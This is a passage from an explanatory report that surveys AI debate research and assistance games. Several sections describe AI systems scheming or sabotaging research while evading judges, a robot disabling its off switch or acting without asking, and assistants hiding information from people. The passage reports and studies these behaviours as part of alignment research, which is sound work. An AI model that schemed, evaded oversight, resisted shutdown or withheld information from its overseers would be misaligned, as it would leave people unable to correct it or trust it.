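The proof also needed a correction. An earlier version defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given the others), which made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen of Berkeley, and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin, found and fixed the error, and all three are now co-authors.

### The UK safety case sketch

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) asked what else a developer would need before relying on this theory. All four authors, including Irving, worked at AISI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs is a sketch because much of the evidence does not exist yet.

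In this setting, an AI agent does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre.

| Claim the developer must defend | What it relies on | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well | The agent does not avoid good strategies to keep training from reinforcing them | Nobody knows how to guarantee this |
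| Playing well means being right most of the time | The protocol defeats obfuscation, arguments are stable and human judges have no large systematic biases | The sketch offers no evidence for stability, and good human judgement needs much more work |
| The agent stays accurate in use | Debate training continues throughout deployment | The developer must retrain often enough |
| The remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster | No small set of decisions can do much damage | The argument does not carry over to high-stakes uses |

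For the last claim, Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that each of an agent's mistakes could be as harmful as a capable adversary could make it, since a scheming agent might save its bad behaviour for cases the judges cannot catch. At an error rate of 1%, an agent that makes 10,000 decisions would make about 100 mistakes.

The claim about playing well needs a mathematical proof that debate gives the same answers as a full examination of every argument and counterargument. Buhl and colleagues had in mind prover-estimator debate, which was then unpublished. They did not think a developer could yet make a strong safety argument from the sketch. The gap in the first claim seems especially serious, because a theorem about equilibrium helps little if an agent can prevent training from reaching equilibrium.

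### How independent is the theory?

Irving's career explains much of the pattern. In *Why I joined AISI*, he says he led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and then the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. He left DeepMind for AISI in December 2023 and started work there the following April. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls expecting to set technical safety research aside when he made the move, which he now calls "a bad take". He then moved to Resolution, whose research plans include the theory of debate. Its founding team also includes Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch.

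| Work | Irving's employer | Other institutions represented |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Google DeepMind | None |
| Safety case sketch (2025) | AISI | Centre for the Governance of AI, New York University |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025, revised 2026) | AISI, then Resolution | Google DeepMind, UC Berkeley, UT Austin |
| How much a judge must read (2026) | AISI | Google DeepMind, University of Haifa, Rutgers |

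All four papers count as inside work because Irving is an author, and the work on obfuscated arguments counts because of Christiano. But this classification understates outside involvement. Five co-authors on the two most recent papers were at universities, and three of them corrected the main theorem of one of those papers. Work on debate also continued at DeepMind after Irving left, as Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras stayed there and kept writing with him.

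Theory by people outside this circle is harder to find, though it began early. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), which none of the originators co-wrote, modelled the 2018 game. Complexity theorists had studied judges and competing provers decades before anyone applied the idea to AI safety, so specialists had earlier work to build on.

The clearest recent candidate for independent follow-up is *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026). It acknowledges support from Canada's research council and the Vector Institute in Toronto, with additional money from a British government agency and Coefficient Giving. OpenAI provided access to its models through a programme for academics. None of this suggests that the authors shared an employer or supervisor with an originator of debate, so the paper probably counts as independent.

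*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) is a less clear case. It acknowledges the funding of two people whose initials match those of Li and Xun, who had already worked with Irving on the prover-estimator proof. The paper may be an example of outsiders joining an originator's project and then continuing on their own.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a different objection: a debater can answer honestly and still use the transcript to disclose information it should not. The paper's summary of the field shows how much the theory depends on Irving, who co-wrote six of the seven works it cites on debate and scalable oversight. The exception is the MIT study of scaling laws.

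University researchers now contribute to the theory, and some may work on it without Irving. But he co-wrote both main replies to the obfuscation problem, so debate theory is still much less independent of him than the number of institutions suggests.

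## Who outside the original team tested debate, and what did they find?

The best-known tests of debate since 2018 come from New York University (NYU), Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The earliest found no benefit, but later ones found a clear benefit when the debaters could read a text the judge could not see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate usually helped only a little or not at all.

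### The null results of 2022

Samuel Bowman's group at NYU tested debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for the right answer and for a tempting wrong one. Each argument was limited to 500 characters and came with one to three short extracts from the passage.

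The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. Each time, they saw either the story alone, the story with the extracts, or the story with both the extracts and the arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and extracts. Adding the arguments brought no clear benefit, and a quarter of the workers surveyed afterwards said they mistrusted them.

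Parrish and colleagues thought the arguments might have failed because the writers worked independently, so neither pointed out the flaws in the other's case. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added written rebuttals, used more careful judges (the best 16 of 32 freelancers), and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time when they saw no arguments, 72.8% when they saw arguments, and 72.2% after also reading the rebuttals. The gap was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the pay scheme rewarded judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure.

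Both experiments were harder tests of debate than they might seem, because the judges could look at the story themselves and the comparison group already had the useful extracts. To help, the arguments had to add something beyond that evidence. Parrish and colleagues described the first study as limited in scope and not strong evidence against debate in general.

### Hiding the story from the judge

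In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael, Salsabila Mahdi, David Rein and four colleagues, most of them in the same NYU group, no longer let judges read the story. Judges saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted. The 19 participants, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, served as both debaters and judges.

Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for an answer assigned at random and so is wrong half the time. They meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where a model has learned to sound right to people who can't check it. Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also about a third shorter. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, often by withholding the decisive passage, which a debate opponent could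 have quoted.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. Consultancy looked safe with GPT-4 largely because the model was bad at deception. Judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

Accuracy also hides how confident the judges were. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by

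log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50–50 at the start and stops there scores −1. One who ends up 95% sure of the wrong answer scores below −4. Human debates averaged −0.89, while human consultancy and both GPT-4 conditions averaged between −1.16 and −1.24. By this measure, judges in those three conditions would have done better to flip a coin, even though they picked the right answer at least 74% of the time.

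Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got debate between language models to work on the same kind of question. Their strongest debaters wrote 16 candidate arguments for each turn, and another model picked the most persuasive. A separate tool marked each quotation that matched the story, and judges were told to trust only those. Debates lasted three rounds, with a 900-word limit for the whole transcript.

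| Study | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Khan and colleagues also asked what happens as debaters become more persuasive, since training would push them that way. They ran a tournament among 20 versions of four language models and rated each by which opponents it beat, as in chess. Judges were more accurate when watching highly rated debaters, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This seems to be because skill helped debaters arguing the honest side more than those arguing the dishonest side, which is roughly what Irving and colleagues had hoped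 in 2018.

The result depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues warned that without them, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge couldn't tell.

These experiments also test a looser version of debate than the original. In the 2018 proposal, the debate narrows to one small point that the judge can check. Bowman and Tamera Lanham, a colleague at Anthropic, drafted a joint NYU–Anthropic agenda that dropped this rule. Their judge reads the whole exchange, is trained to judge, and may leave a debate undecided if neither side makes a complete case. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman says he hopes people will fully understand why an answer is correct, without having to defer to the model.

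### Debate without a hidden text

Hiding a story from the judge is an artificial handicap, because a person supervising a very capable AI system may have all the same documents and still be unable to follow the reasoning. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore tested debate on nine sets of questions, using 128 from each. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. Five hid nothing and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and one used images that everyone could see. Gemini Pro 1.5 did the debating, and four language models of different strengths did the judging.

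Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. The harder comparison was with a judge who simply answered the question without help:

| Judge | Debate compared with no help, hidden article | Debate compared with no help, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No gain | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

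Kenton and colleagues thought GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were the most informative judges, because they were weaker than the debaters but could still follow them. Debate helped those two only a little or not at all when no information was hidden from the judge. When the debate was about an article the judge couldn't see, every judge did better if given the article instead of the debate.

The team found a clearer advantage for debate when the AI system picked its own side, as it probably would in practice. Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the right answer for 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, so the important cases were the 16% it got wrong. A consultant arguing for its own wrong answer usually convinced the judge. With an opponent present, the judge caught the mistake much more often, though it also rejected somewhat more correct answers. If a developer trained the model on the judge's verdicts,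 consultancy would tend to reinforce the model's existing errors more than debate would.

More persuasive debaters again made judges more accurate, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found. On questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, there was little difference between debaters.

### Training models to debate

The language models discussed so far had been instructed to debate but not trained to do it. This is a large gap in the evidence, because Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, and the theory's claims apply only to debaters that have learned to play well.

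Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, described an early test of debate using Claude 2. Previous efforts at Anthropic had struggled because the models failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater now wrote a single argument without seeing the other side's. Each argument's reward was the judge's score for its answer minus the judge's score for the rival answer. The judge trained alongside the debaters, using the correct answers.

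Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. But Radhakrishnan found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. The reported gain comes from comparing earlier and later judges across the same range of debaters, so it mostly shows that the judge improved.

Samuel Arnesen, Rein and Michael at NYU separated the two effects in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They first trained GPT-4-Turbo to judge, using verdicts that people had given in the two earlier hidden-story studies. They then left the judge alone and trained a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates:

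1. The model debates a copy of itself about a hidden story.
2. At each of its turns, it writes two alternative speeches.
3. The debate continues from both, and the judge reports its confidence at the end of each branch.
4. Training makes the model more likely to give the speech that led to higher confidence in its side.

The debater gets no information about which answer is correct in this training loop, but the judge's accuracy still rose by four percentage points. After training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words, whereas a model trained as a consultant quoted less and repeated itself more. The debaters' tactics also worked on GPT-4o, a judge they had not trained against, while the consultant's tactics carried over much less reliably.

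Arnesen and colleagues also compared debate with stronger versions of consultancy, and this comparison is less flattering:

| Method | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's case separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, with no replies | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with replies | 77% |

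Most of the benefit came from hearing both sides. Replies added at most two points, and single-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, worked as well as two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues concluded that refutation did not yet play a role in the judge's decisions. This is a problem for the 2018 proposal, which rests on the idea that an honest debater can expose a lie.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) also trains a strong model on the verdicts of a weaker, fixed judge. (RLAIF is RLHF with feedback from an AI model instead of a person.) Much other research on models that train against themselves uses an answer key or the rules of a game to decide who wins. Here the model can earn reward by fooling the judge, which makes the experiment riskier and closer to the real problem.

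*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that Lang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a weak supervisor on text from strong debaters, as part of research on weak-to-strong generalization. Success would show that debate can teach a supervisor, but would provide less evidence about whether a supervisor who learns nothing can still keep a stronger model honest.

### Judges with opinions

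In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, where people have a stake in the answer, unlike readers of an unfamiliar science-fiction story. They recruited some judges with mainstream views and others who were sceptical, and measured the judges' accuracy before and after they heard from AI systems. Accuracy rose by 6.9% after debate and fell by 1.3% after consultancy. Judges also abandoned correct beliefs less often with debate.

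Rahman and colleagues then assigned language models the backgrounds of different kinds of people and had the models judge the same way. With debate, these simulated judges were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Khan and colleagues had found the opposite a year earlier, when people were more accurate than language models under every protocol.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. Neither result is strong evidence. The fall could easily be chance (p = .068). The rise only just passes the usual .05 threshold (p = .044), and a couple of comparisons out of 40 would pass it by luck.

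A judge can improve a lot after a debate and still be less accurate than one who was more accurate to begin with. A large improvement among human judges therefore does not show that people are better judges than AI models, a claim that would contradict Rahman and colleagues.

### Why the results differ

The most important difference between the studies is whether the debaters know something the judge doesn't. If they do, the debate gives the judge evidence, and almost any method that does so will beat guessing. Otherwise, debate can help only by improving the judge's reasoning, and there is much less evidence that it does. Arnesen and colleagues cite one of the exceptions, a 2024 experiment by Charlie George, Justin Reppert and Andreas Stuhlmüller in which GPT-3.5 successfully judged much stronger debaters on general-knowledge questions.

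The hidden text is also the best explanation for the change between 2022 and 2023. Michael and colleagues had also credited longer debates and the judge's freedom to ask questions, but later experiments cast doubt on both. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. The debaters in these later experiments were language models, though, and may have been bad at using the extra turns, so human debaters might still benefit from them.

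Debate's advantage depends heavily on which version of consultancy it is compared with. A judge that always agrees with the consultant will score exactly 50%, because the consultant is right half the time. Arnesen and colleagues report that the language-model judge in Khan's study agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which would explain a consultancy score as low as 54%. Debate's lead in that study was 22 points. With a judge trained out of this habit, the lead was nine points, and against double consultancy it was two. The studies used different debaters, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the original gap seems to have come from the judge believing consultants too readily.

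Judges also need to be able to follow the argument. Gemma 7B gained nothing from debate as a judge, even when the article was hidden from it. Kenton and colleagues suspected that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions but not to judge debates. If so, a little practice at judging might help, and Radhakrishnan's results fit that suggestion.

Training the debaters may also matter, though the evidence is limited. In the DeepMind study, picking the most persuasive of four arguments did not noticeably improve the judge's accuracy, but training the debaters did in the later NYU study. The NYU experiment used only stories hidden from the judge, so it does not show that training would make debate work on questions where nothing is hidden.

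### Deceptive and superhuman systems

These experiments use questions with two possible answers, one of which is known to be correct. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) describes a more realistic use of oversight: checking a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment that the reader doesn't know enough to evaluate. No experiment here tests anything close to that. The 2025 MIT study also gives some reason for caution, since debate succeeded less often as the gap between overseer and system grew.

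Another problem is that nearly all the models had been trained with RLHF, which usually encourages honesty. Both Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues point out that such models may argue less forcefully for wrong answers. If so, the experiments make debate look safer than it would be with a deceptive model.

One critic in an online discussion of the DeepMind paper argued that debate does not seem to address scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. The critic also knew of no research likely to show when debate would fail catastrophically, and worried that encouraging results would lead developers to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

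Another participant replied that debate could work on a scheming system only slightly smarter than people, as long as no single mistake was disastrous. A schemer still has to argue as convincingly as it can on most questions, because training would remove any other behaviour. A trained judge who hears two such debaters should do better than a judge thinking alone. Researchers could test this by training models to sabotage research in some other field and checking whether debate exposes the sabotage.

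Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper, replied to the point about risk-taking that the same argument would count against most safety work in other fields, including seat belts, which have reduced harm overall. He also saw debate as a method to use until AI systems can take over the research from people, and was less concerned with whether it works for systems of unlimited ability.

The reply about scheming is reasonable, but it assumes that training will discover the model's best arguments. In the hardest case, a scheming model might deliberately avoid making them. The AISI safety case sketch identified the same gap and had no way to close it. Until someone tests debate on models trained to deceive, the experiments provide little evidence for or against this objection.

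### How independent were the tests?

No originator of debate was an author on any of the main experiments up to 2024, so none of them is inside work under the rule used for the theory papers. Several are mixed, mainly because of links to Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive.

| Study | Relevant ties | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn (2022) | Authors list only NYU and Stony Brook University | Outside |
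| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn (2022) | Same universities, but Bowman was about to publish with Amodei | Outside, narrowly |
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | Bowman at Anthropic | Mixed |
| Radhakrishnan (2023) | Research done at Anthropic | Mixed |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | Four authors at Anthropic, which also gave funding | Mixed |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | All at DeepMind, which Irving had left | Outside on paper, mixed in substance |
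| Arnesen and colleagues (2024) | Authors list only NYU | Outside |

The two-turn paper appeared in October 2022. A month later, Bowman and colleagues, including Amodei and Ethan Perez, published their experiment on scalable oversight. Perez had also worked on the single-turn paper. The NYU group probably began testing debate independently and later became involved in Anthropic's research.

Training programmes can spread debate research to new people, as happened with Khan's paper. Two of its three lead authors, John Hughes and Dan Valentine, took part in MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, and MATS funded both of them for part of the project. They were still working with Anthropic staff, however.

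The DeepMind paper is the hardest to classify. Irving had left DeepMind seven months before it came out, but one of its authors, Jonah Brown-Cohen, had written the doubly-efficient debate paper with him the year before. It makes more sense to see the experiments as a continuation of debate research at DeepMind than as new work by outsiders.

Arnesen's paper qualifies as outside work, though it grew out of the same joint agenda. Grants to Bowman partly funded it, and its training data came from the two mixed studies before it. Based on the authors' affiliations alone, four papers qualify: the DeepMind paper and three from one NYU group. The later studies by Rahman and Lang probably extend the testing to more groups, which matters as much as their results.

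The NYU group's record is still a good sign for the research. The group published two null results before its first positive one, and its later work showed that debate's lead over consultancy was smaller than it had seemed. Outside researchers should provide this kind of scrutiny, although the NYU group was getting closer to the originators.

### Do AI developers use debate?

Anthropic has trained models to debate, but only for research. Radhakrishnan wanted to find out whether models at the level of Claude 2 were good enough for studying debate at all, and he proposed following up with more tasks, human judges and tests against models that scheme. Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind did not train models to debate in their study and listed such training as the most immediate future work.

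No developer appears to have said publicly that it uses debate to train a product. By contrast, people are already applying AI control to AI agents as they run, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. AI control is a set of safeguards meant to work even if a model is trying to subvert them.

The experiments suggest one plausible reason. Debate takes more work than asking a model for an answer, since at least two copies have to argue and a judge has to read the result. The experiments have not yet shown a reliable gain over letting the judge answer alone when the judge has the same information as the debaters, as in much of the mathematics and coding that developers care about.

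## How do assistance games work, and who in universities took them up?

Assistance games attracted people who could prove theorems, because Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell had published the idea as a mathematical definition, while debate attracted people who could run language models against each other. Game theorists, roboticists and philosophers have worked on assistance games, mostly in universities. Many of them used the same small example, in which a robot has to decide whether to let a person switch it off.

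### The game

An assistance game has two players, a human and a robot, who act in the same world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it with:

- a set of states that the world can be in
- two sets of actions, one for each player
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a reward function, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which scores the state s, the human's action aᴴ and the robot's action aᴿ
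- a starting distribution over states and values of θ, which both players know
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

The parameter θ (theta) stands for what the human wants. Only the human sees it, but both players receive the same reward. At each step, each player sees the current state, chooses an action and finds out what the other did. The robot starts with a belief, meaning a probability for each possible θ, and updates that belief as it watches the human.

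The robot's objective is always to maximise the human's reward, and only its estimate of the reward parameters, θ, changes. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee. If it copied the person's reward function instead, it might try to get coffee for itself.

Assistance games had a precedent in the work of Fern and colleagues, who in 2014 described a digital assistant that infers a user's hidden goal and helps the user reach it. They treated the user as part of the environment, so their model did not allow for users who change their behaviour to teach the assistant.

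### Reducing two players to one

Games with private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player's best action can depend on everything that player has seen. Assistance games are easier because the only private information is θ, which stays fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a decision problem for one imaginary coordinator. The coordinator sees everything the two players both see. It tells the robot what to do and gives the human a list of instructions, such as "if you want coffee, go to the kitchen; if you want tea, stay here". The human follows whichever instruction matches θ.

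The coordinator's task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that cannot see the full state of its world. With 100 states and five values of θ, the coordinator has to keep track of only 500 combinations. Because the task is a POMDP, the robot can also forget the history of the game, as long as it remembers its current belief about θ.

This is still a hard problem, because if the human has four possible actions and θ has five possible values, the coordinator has 4⁵ = 1,024 lists to choose from at every step. The calculation also assumes that both players follow a plan worked out in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called clearly infeasible in reality.

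### Why teaching can beat expert demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning, the older method that gave CIRL its name, infers a reward function from an expert's performance of a task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that performing the task expertly is often a poor way to teach that function.

In their example, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot starts out thinking that every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Suppose θ is really 0.49, so the person likes staples very slightly more. If the robot expects an expert demonstration, the two most relevant choices lead to these results:

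| Person makes | Value | Robot's average estimate of θ | Robot makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

An expert would make two staples, because that earns 0.02 more right away. But the robot would then conclude that the person strongly prefers staples, and that mistake would lose 4.10, so someone who understands how the robot learns will make one of each.

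With the best joint plan, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ), are worth the same as 51 of each item, which are always worth 51 in total. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward settings. The expert demonstration went straight to the best spot on the map and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstration also visited other good areas, and the robot did better afterwards. But both players were computer programs, so the experiment doesn't show that people would teach this way.

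### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) applied the same idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. They asked whether a robot unsure of its goal would behave differently.

The robot has three options. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10:

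- **Acting** is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- **Switching off** is worth 0.
- **Deferring** to a human who always chooses correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

Deferring is the better choice because the human's decision gives the robot information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the switch worked at random, the robot would have no such reason to leave it alone.

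People make mistakes, however. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Deferring to the human is worth 4 if the human is wrong 20% of the time, but only 1 if the human is wrong half the time. If the human is wrong more than 40% of the time, the robot does better to act without asking.

The threshold of 0.4 equals the probability that the action is harmful. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the action is to be harmful. A robot that was 95% sure of its action would stop deferring to anyone who erred more than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted that this is sometimes the right outcome. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

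They modelled human error in a slightly more realistic way, with mistakes becoming rarer as the stakes rise. The human allows an action worth U with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a higher β means less reliable choices. In the example above, β = 10 gives an error rate of about 27%, and deferring is worth about 3.3. At β = 50 the error rate is 45%, so the robot acts.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then struggle to propose anything useful. In simulations, extra uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the robot can learn about the human's wishes only from the switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide for itself. Critics later developed this possibility into a broader objection.

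### What game theorists changed

Tobias Wängberg and Mikael Böörs at Linköping University and three researchers at the Australian National University were among the first outsiders to extend the model. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017), they objected that the Berkeley team had assumed a bell-shaped belief and one particular pattern of human error. Their version works for any belief and any error pattern. It gives the value of deferring as

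p × r₁ × g + (1 − p) × (1 − r₂) × b,

where p is the probability that the action is good, g is its average value if good, and b is its average value if bad, which is negative. The human correctly allows good actions with probability r₁ and correctly blocks bad ones with probability r₂. Setting both to 1 − e, with the payoffs used above, gives 6 − 10e again.

Separating r₁ from r₂ shows that the type of mistake matters. Deferring is worth 3 if the person blocks every bad action but also half the good ones, and 4 if they allow every good action but also half the bad ones. If they approve everything, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting, so the robot has no reason to ask.

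Alessio Benavoli of Trinity College Dublin, with Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon of the IDSIA institute in Lugano, criticised both earlier models in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025). They found it odd that Wängberg and colleagues represented an erring person as someone trying to minimise their own utility. That is a fair complaint about realism, but it barely affects the arithmetic, since a person who errs when choosing between two options must have chosen the worse one. Their more serious complaint is that the robot in the 2017 model never learns what the person prefers.

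In their own model, the person first sends the robot a message containing some preferences, for example about the amount of butter in a risotto. The robot sees comparisons such as "6.5 units is better than 3.5" and infers the person's taste using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a curve along with its uncertainty. It can then make a new recipe, propose it and wait, or do nothing. The person's choices are noisy because similar risottos are hard to tell apart. If two recipes are equally good, the person picks at random, but if the gap in quality equals the noise parameter σ, they pick the better one about 84% of the time.

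Benavoli and colleagues reproduced the main results of the 2016 paper with this learning step included. They also showed that the human has no reason to lie in the message and extended the analysis to people who cannot rank some options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies the same kind of signalling model to assistance games in general, with a customer-service assistant as an example.

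At Berkeley, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied how a human and an assistant can learn a shared code over many rounds of play. Even with only ten possible wishes and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of strategies. Their algorithms guarantee that, over enough rounds, the players earn about 63% of what the best fixed pair would have earned. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, they also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game.

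Learning can be slow, since halving the average shortfall from that 63% target takes roughly 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players agree on part of the code beforehand. The setup also assumes that the assistant sees the reward after every round, but people don't usually score everything an assistant does.

### When the robot knows more than the person

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. In two papers from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), researchers dropped this assumption and found that some of the game's reassuring results no longer held.

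Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave an example about deleting files. A person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The AI system has some code that works on only one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only the AI system knows which. Running the code has these payoffs:

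| Operating system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI system always asks first. The person doesn't know whether the code is older or newer, so their best policy is to allow it on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair do better if the AI system runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The AI system therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and it fully shares their goals.

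Garber and colleagues proved that giving the person more information, or the AI system less, can make the system defer less often, so neither is a reliable remedy. This weakens the case for relying on uncertainty alone, since the systems people most need to be able to switch off are likely to know things that people don't.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, asked whether an assistant that shares a person's goals would ever hide information from them. They counted an action as interference if another action would have had the same effects and left the person better informed. They found three reasons for an assistant to interfere:

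- **Sending a signal:** The assistant may know something it can't say directly, and hiding one piece of information can communicate another that matters more.
- **Asking a question:** If the person considers only immediate results, the assistant may hide information to see which option the person then picks. This reason disappears if the person can simply state their preferences.
- **Simplifying a choice:** If the person makes more mistakes when given all the facts, the assistant may leave some out.

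The signalling result seems to contradict a basic theorem of decision theory, that free information can't hurt. Emmons and colleagues resolved the conflict by looking at the assistant's whole strategy rather than its individual actions. They proved that there is always an optimal solution without interference at the level of strategy, though it may require a code that no real person would use.

### Robots and language

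The main obstacle to using assistance games in robotics has been computing time. Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac of Princeton University looked for games that a robot can solve while it works with someone. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), they studied a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build a shape that only the person knows.

Suppose two blocks are already stacked. To build shape A, the next block has to go at the side. To build shape B, it can go at the side or on top. The person wants A and puts a block at the side. A robot that expects ordinary expert behaviour assumes that everyone building A would do this, along with half of the people building B. If it began with a probability p that the shape was A, its new probability is

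p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p).

Starting from 30%, the robot reaches only 46%, so it still builds B. Whenever p is below one third, the person cannot stop the robot from building the wrong shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead assumes that the person is trying to teach it. Someone who wanted B could have made that clear by putting the block on top, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean A. They proved that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible play for a certain class of games. But a person who wants B and puts a block at the side without thinking may end up with A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the person still has more control overall, because every shape now has a move that produces it.

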